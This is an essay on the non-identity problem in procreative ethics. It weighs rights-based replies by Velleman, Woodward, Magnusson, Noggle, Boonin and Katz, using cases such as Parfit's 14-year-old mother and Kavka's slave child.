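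Parfit suggests that when people cannot give valid consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways they would later endorse. This is essentially the test he applied to the energy policy. Taken literally, it means we should avoid doing things to people that they will not endorse. It does not follow that their endorsement makes an act permissible, and Parfit needs this stronger claim to show that the 14-year-old girl does not wrong her child.

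Parfit also considers the objection that the Consent Principle is superfluous. On this view, an act is wrong because of the facts that give people reason to refuse consent, rather than because they could not rationally consent. Similarly, perhaps the surgeon may operate because this will save the patient's life, and the patient's hypothetical consent adds little. Hurley and Weinberg give a case that supports this suspicion. If you are caught in a blizzard, you may break into someone's cabin to survive, even if the owner has put up a sign forbidding this.

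They also quote Arthur Ripstein observing that we worry about missing consent only when an act would be wrong without it. If he is right, we would have to decide whether the girl's act violates one of her child's rights before asking whether the child has waived it.

### Velleman's birthright

David Velleman (2008), in *Persons in Prospect*, defends the right that Parfit thought the child would waive. He claims that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that being born to a 14-year-old does not qualify. This "birthright" requires parents to show due consideration for the importance of human life when they create a person, but it does not protect the child's well-being.

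Velleman argues that the child can be glad to be alive and still assert this right. The child loves himself as the particular person he knows directly, and his mother loves him in the same way. But neither could have had this attachment before he existed, so it couldn't have been a reason for her to have him, whereas she already had her reason for waiting. The child can therefore tell her that he is glad he was born but that she was "wrong to have a child in my case". Velleman thinks the child probably *will* say this when he finds that other children regard themselves as entitled to the best start their parents could provide. The man who wrote to *The Times* evidently disagreed, but Velleman needs only to show that someone could say it without confusion.

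Velleman also doubts that the child's waiver would be valid. Normally, you can keep a right in the hope that the other person will respect it. If they make it clear that they will not, you may waive it only because holding on to a grievance seems petty, and such a waiver would not release them. The girl has not taken away her child's chance of having the right respected, because nobody could ever have given *him* a better start. But he too can only waive the right or complain, so Velleman regards his waiver as less voluntary and therefore questionable.

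The surgeon case differs in this respect. The patient would be giving up a right to keep her arm that the surgeon could have respected by leaving her alone, though she would then have died.

These arguments make it hard to infer a waiver from gladness, but they do not prove that the birthright exists. Someone who thinks the girl owed her child only a life worth living could accept everything Velleman says about waivers and still deny that the child had such a birthright to waive.

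### Is well-being the only reason to consent?

Hurley and Weinberg object that Parfit turns a question about respect into one about well-being. He assumes that people have sufficient reason to consent to whatever benefits them overall, so the child has no reason to withhold consent. But people can reasonably refuse a benefit because of how someone proposes to treat them. The woman whose appearance a surgeon improves while she sleeps may agree that she is better off without agreeing that the surgeon was entitled to operate.

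Hurley and Weinberg add that we should not take the child's preference for existing as consent, because the alternative is so bad. They compare it to the robber's threat "Your life with a serious disability or your life!" This comparison is not very persuasive, because the surgeon's patient faces an equally grim choice between her arm and her life, and we still give weight to what she would choose. They could reply that the surgeon did not create the patient's predicament, whereas the child is in his because of his mother's wrongful act. But this reply assumes that she wronged him, which is the point in dispute.

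Hurley and Weinberg also argue from Parfit's own view of the 14-year-old mother. Parfit thinks her child can be glad that she had him and still agree that it would have been better if she had waited. His gladness does not remove this impersonal objection, so they ask why it should remove his personal complaint. Parfit could answer that only the complaint belongs to the child, just as a creditor can cancel a debt owed to him but not the debtor's taxes. But this shows only that the child can waive his right, and being glad to be alive is not enough to waive it.

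Hurley and Weinberg therefore show that "he has no complaint" does not follow from "he is no worse off", but not that the child had a claim against his mother to begin with. They acknowledge that moral theories of the kind they favour will disagree about which acts of procreation violate a child's claims.

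## The slave child: does the argument carry over to people not yet conceived?

The airline case shows at most that an act can wrong an existing person without leaving him worse off. Woodward needs to show more, because he thinks a choice can wrong the very person it brings into existence. The example that makes this easiest to believe is Gregory Kavka's, from 1982. A couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man, who pays them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand the child over at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had turned down the money, they would almost certainly have had a different child or none.

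Kavka called the couple's conduct "outrageous", but they have not harmed the child in the comparative sense, because he would not otherwise have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple rights-based explanation of the wrong. Everyone has a right not to be born a slave or made into one, and the couple violate this right by signing the contract and then having the child. The child therefore has a complaint of his own, just as Smith does.

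The example is slightly too easy, though, because handing the child over harms him in the ordinary way. By then he exists and would be much better off free, and the couple could break the contract and keep him, since no agreement to sell a person is morally binding. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, mentions a similar complication in the case of Parfit's 14-year-old girl, who could have her child and let better-prepared parents adopt him.

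Kavka's example becomes a true non-identity case if the wealthy man will seize the child whatever the couple do after the birth. The couple can then keep this child out of slavery only by never conceiving him. Taking the money and conceiving him still seems appalling, but his complaint against them can now only be about that decision.

### Smith and the slave child compared

The most obvious difference is that Smith exists when the agent refuses him, but the child does not exist when the couple sign. Some philosophers infer that the couple can't violate the child's rights, because he has none yet. Magnusson answers with an example of Feinberg's. A criminal hides a bomb in a kindergarten closet and sets it to go off in six years. It kills and mutilates five-year-olds who did not exist when he planted it. He has clearly violated their rights, and it's enough that they had those rights when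 the bomb exploded.

The philosopher David Heyd raises a related worry, that rights belong to identifiable people. Anyone at the airport could have pointed to Smith, but before conception "the couple's child" might be any of countless people. Magnusson replies that Smith has his right as a citizen and an equal, not because he grew from a particular egg and sperm, and that the airline would have wronged Jones or Brown in the same way. This seems correct. The couple don't need to know who their child will be, because they know that he will be a human being and a slave.

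A third, more important difference is that the couple could do nothing that would both respect this child's right and allow him to exist. The criminal, by contrast, could have left the bomb at home, and the same children could have sat in the classroom unhurt. The airline could have sold Smith a ticket, and he would have been there to receive it, though he would have died soon afterwards.

The slave child case causes trouble for the argument from specific interests. Smith is better off overall, but his interest in buying things on equal terms fared worse than it would have if the agent had treated him properly. The slave child's interest in freedom would not have fared any better if the couple had refused the contract, because the child would never have existed.

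Perhaps a person can have a complaint even if the interest his right protects would have fared no better otherwise. Suppose a second agent would also have refused Smith because of his race. Then Smith would not have bought his ticket on equal terms whatever the first agent did. The first agent has still discriminated against him, so Smith has a complaint. But Smith *could* have received equal treatment if both agents had behaved decently, whereas the slave child could never have been free.

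Real examples of people who benefit from a wrong tend to have the same limitation. Magnusson describes factory workers in poor countries who do dangerous jobs for low pay and have no better work available. Their employer may leave them better off and still wrong them by underpaying them. But the employer could have paid those same workers more.

### The promise that nobody can keep

Parfit raised this difficulty in 1984. The 14-year-old girl could not have fulfilled her child's right to a good start, because she could only have given a good start to a different child. If people can have a duty only to do what is possible, it is hard to see how she violated a duty to the child she had.

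Woodward answers by looking at what she did earlier. According to Noggle (2018), in *Impossible obligations and the non-identity problem*, Woodward holds that it can be wrong to do something that creates an obligation and also makes "failure to meet" it unavoidable. In his supporting example, as Noggle tells it, Xavier promises Penelope to do two things, knowing that doing the first will make the second impossible. When the time comes, Xavier can't do both, and it would be odd to insist that he should, but he was wrong to make the promise.

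Woodward applies this to the 14-year-old, whom he calls Alma. If she has a child, she will owe the child things she is very unlikely to be able to provide. When she fails, the child has a complaint "based on a wrong done to the child". The argument fits Kavka's couple even better, because parents have an obligation to protect their child from slavery, and this couple take on that obligation knowing they will fail.

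Noggle reports a good objection from Boonin. Xavier's promise is wrong because Penelope *already* has a right that people not make false promises to her. We don't need to say that he also wronged her by creating a new obligation that he couldn't meet. An unconceived child has no earlier right of this kind, so the explanation does not carry over. Penelope also resembles Smith in the most important respect. If Xavier had kept quiet, she would still have existed and could have made other plans.

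Magnusson defends the comparison with two more promises. In one, he promises to help paint your house and then can't because he is hungover. In the other, he promises even though he knows a heart condition prevents him from doing physical work. He isn't responsible for the heart condition, but he wrongs you by promising anyway. Likewise, parents may be blameless for a congenital disorder that they know any child of theirs will have, but still wrong the child by conceiving. This shows that causing the disability isn't necessary for wrongdoing, but it doesn't answer Boonin, because you are also entitled to an honest promise.

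Noggle tries to avoid the objection with a broader principle, which forbids people from deliberately making it impossible to do what would otherwise have been their duty, whether or not that duty already exists. For example, Pete gives away his car so that he can't drive to campus for the 8:00 a.m. class he is supposed to teach. Wally, a philosopher who barely passed high school calculus, volunteers to teach advanced calculus to get out of an early class in business ethics. Noggle adds that Wally still seems to have acted wrongly even if his students get such good help from tutors that they do at least as well as they would have with a competent teacher.

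These examples are persuasive, but the principle doesn't establish Woodward's claim that the child has a grievance. Noggle thinks such people are wrong to treat their obligations as things to dodge when inconvenient, and that this would be wrong even if the child waived any complaint. He uses the principle to condemn Wilma, who conceives a blind child because waiting is a nuisance, without claiming that she wrongs the child.

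### Can there be a right that nobody could have fulfilled?

Magnusson also argues directly for the child's right. Existing children have rights to such things as food, shelter, health and protection from abuse. He thinks it follows that any child we create has a right to be born into conditions where people can fulfil those rights. He regards this as a corollary of rights we already accept rather than a device for solving the non-identity problem.

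This is helpful, but calling it a corollary understates the step. A hungry child's right to food requires somebody to feed her, while the further right requires somebody not to conceive her, which would not provide her with food. A critic can accept the first right, and accept that creating a child who will starve is wrong, but still doubt that the child herself holds the second right.

Magnusson makes a better point against the many critics who say that a child is owed only a life worth living. They chose this standard because a child whose life falls below it is arguably worse off for existing. But if an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off, there's no obvious reason to draw the line there. We don't think parents of an existing child have done enough once her life is barely worth living.

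He also thinks that the child's predicament can't excuse the people who put him in it. Magnusson changes Parfit's surgeon case so that the surgeon deliberately crashed into the patient's car in order to operate. Nobody would excuse this surgeon because the patient needed the operation. But the surgeon took away the two healthy arms the patient had before the crash, whereas Kavka's couple took nothing from their child.

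Any comparison with a person who already exists therefore seems to omit the feature that makes these cases puzzling. Heyd's conclusion that it is a mistake to apply rights to these cases at all seems too strong, since the slave child can intelligibly tell his parents that they should never have agreed to create a slave. But the main support for his right is how wrong the contract seems, and comparisons with Smith or Penelope support it much less.

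### Enslaved parents, poor parents and parents' rights

Even if the child has such a right, the right may imply that too many people act wrongly. Any child of a couple who are slaves and cannot escape will also be a slave. If Kavka's couple act wrongly because their child has a right not to be born a slave, the enslaved couple apparently also act wrongly if they have a child, which is hard to accept.

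Hallie Liberto answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Kavka's couple wrongfully exploit their child by treating him unfairly compared with people who already exist. The enslaved couple do not exploit theirs, and the slaveholders and the society that supports them remain responsible for that child's slavery. Her account fits our judgments about both couples. It also makes waiver less of a problem, since people can be exploited even when they would agree to the arrangement.

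But exploitation does not cover every non-identity case. The Stanford entry mentions a policy of using up natural resources that brings no gain to people alive now, in a case where new technology leaves future people much richer than people today. Using up the resources might still be wrong, but it would be odd to call it exploitation. It would also be odd to say that the 14-year-old girl exploits her child.

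A defender of rights could also point out that Woodward says only that it *can* be wrong to take on obligations one will fail to meet. The enslaved couple have a powerful reason to have a child, since their owner has denied them nearly everything else that makes life good, while the only reason Kavka's couple have is the $50,000. This defence allows that the enslaved parents' act was justified, and it doesn't need the idea of exploitation. Its drawback is that the parents' reasons can then outweigh the child's right.

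David Wasserman raises a more everyday version of the objection. If children have a right to much more than a life worth living, then people who are poor, or who live in violent or unstable places, may wrong their children merely by having them. David DeGrazia would excuse parents whose circumstances are beyond their control. Magnusson thinks this is unnecessary, because poverty reduces the parents' blame and gives the rest of us a reason to help them, but he says their children may still have been wronged. After all, we already accept that some people should not raise children, even if they are unfit only because of their own traumatic childhoods.

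This last comparison is weaker than it looks. We stop an unfit parent from raising a child so that the child can grow up better somewhere else, but no child grows up better because a poor couple remain childless. Magnusson's position is consistent, though it implies that the enslaved couple wrong their child, however little we blame them.

Ingmar Persson objects that parents have rights too. A couple who choose to have a child with Huntington's disease or hereditary deafness, when they could have had a less impaired child, might say they are using their own bodies as they see fit. The child's supposed right and the couple's right to procreate can't both be respected, so a theory that includes both may be inconsistent.

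This would be a problem only if both rights were unlimited. My right to drive my car does not include a right to drive it through your fence, and a right to have children hardly includes a right to produce them for sale as slaves. A right to procreate might also be only a right not to be interfered with. The government may have no right to stop the 14-year-old girl from having a baby, even if she wrongs the baby by having it. Persson's objection is stronger in the case of hereditary deafness, but it is also much less clear that the child has a right to be born without that condition.

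### Boonin and Katz: wrong, but a wrong to whom?

Boonin accepts that harmless wrongs exist. He discusses a police officer who steals $5,000 from you when he would otherwise have cost you $8,000. The officer leaves you $3,000 better off, so he hasn't harmed you, but he had no right to your money. But Boonin denies that any wrong of this kind occurs when Wilma conceives Pebbles. He therefore says, in a remark Gardner quotes, that the premise "no harm, no wrong" is "true enough" for the purposes of the non-identity problem.

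Boonin presses defenders of rights to say which right Wilma violates and who has it. Rahul Kumar answers that "Wilma's child", whoever that turns out to be, has a right to have their vital interests given proper weight. Boonin compares this with saying that Wilma's child has a right to a US passport, which makes sense if it means that whichever child she has will be entitled to one. On that reading, Pebbles has a right that Wilma give proper weight to Pebbles's interests, but Wilma has done as well for Pebbles as she could, so she hasn't violated it. If "Wilma's child" instead means a position that either Pebbles or the sighted Rocks could fill, Wilma has filled it badly, but a position has no interests and can't hold rights.

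Kumar might say that Pebbles has a right concerning how Wilma fills the position. Boonin finds this contrived. Bob has a right that Sue, a stranger, not read his emails, but no right that she not read another stranger's emails.

This is a strong argument against a right to due consideration. It works less well against a right not to be a slave, because doing the best you can for a slave doesn't satisfy that right. A similar reply for Pebbles would need something like a right not to be born blind, which is much harder to believe in. Boonin imagines Betty, who slightly prefers to have a child and can only have a blind one. He finds it far less plausible that Betty acts wrongly than that Wilma does nothing wrong. So a rights-based reply might succeed for the slave child but fail for Pebbles.

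Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, has a similar doubt about replies based on Scanlon's view that right and wrong depend on what people could justify to one another. Katz agrees that Wilma can be acting wrongly on such a view. A principle requiring parents to take easy precautions burdens parents slightly and spares future children a lot of hardship, so nobody could reasonably reject it. But it doesn't follow that Wilma wrongs Pebbles.

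Suppose Abraham drives home drunk and passes Bill on the road without hitting him. He has wronged Bill by putting him at risk. If Bill had stayed at home, Abraham would have broken the same rule without wronging him. So we have to ask separately whether Wilma can justify her act to Pebbles. Katz thinks that Pebbles could reasonably count her blindness against the act, and her relationships and the music she loves in its favour. He concludes only that it is unclear whether Wilma has wronged her. A slave could surely give a much firmer answer, because he objects to being owned, and his owners can hardly justify that to him by pointing out that he enjoys music.

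### What the two medical programmes leave for rights to explain

Part of the reason against Wilma's choice does not seem to depend on anyone's rights. For example, Parfit judged a medical programme that cures children during pregnancy no more worthwhile than one that gets women to delay conception.

Suppose the only moral reason to fund either programme were to avoid violating rights, and the handicap were too mild to violate any right a child might have about the conditions of her birth. If the government cancelled the first programme, the children it would have cured could still complain. Cancelling the second would give nobody a complaint, so there would be no moral reason to fund it. That conclusion seems clearly wrong, because with the second programme 1,000 children a year would have healthier lives than the children who would otherwise be born in their place.

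A defender of rights could say that even a mild handicap violates a right. Cancelling either programme would then leave 1,000 people with a complaint, as Parfit's judgment seems to require. But Betty would then violate her child's right too. The problem would also arise again in any choice between two children whose lives would both be good enough to satisfy their rights, if one life would be much better than the other.

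The more sensible answer is that rights are only one source of moral reasons, and Magnusson says his view is compatible with this. There can be an impersonal reason to have the child whose life would go better, and the child who is born can sometimes also have a complaint. Parfit's programmes don't count against this combination.

The impersonal reason does not make the child's complaint redundant either. Suppose Kavka's couple would have had no child if they had turned down the contract. Then they could not have had a better-off child instead. If we simply add up well-being, the contract may even look like an improvement, since it produces an extra life worth living and $50,000 for the parents. It is at least as natural to say that the couple have wronged the child as to say that slavery makes the world worse in some further way.

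In 2017 Parfit proposed a wide person-affecting principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to explain the reason to wait in terms of benefits to people. On this principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. The principle is "wide" because it can compare benefits to different possible people and count being brought into existence as a benefit. A sighted child would gain more from existing than Pebbles does, which gives Wilma a reason to wait without implying that Pebbles has any complaint. Parfit did not offer this as a complete theory, and said that it "would be only one of our beliefs".
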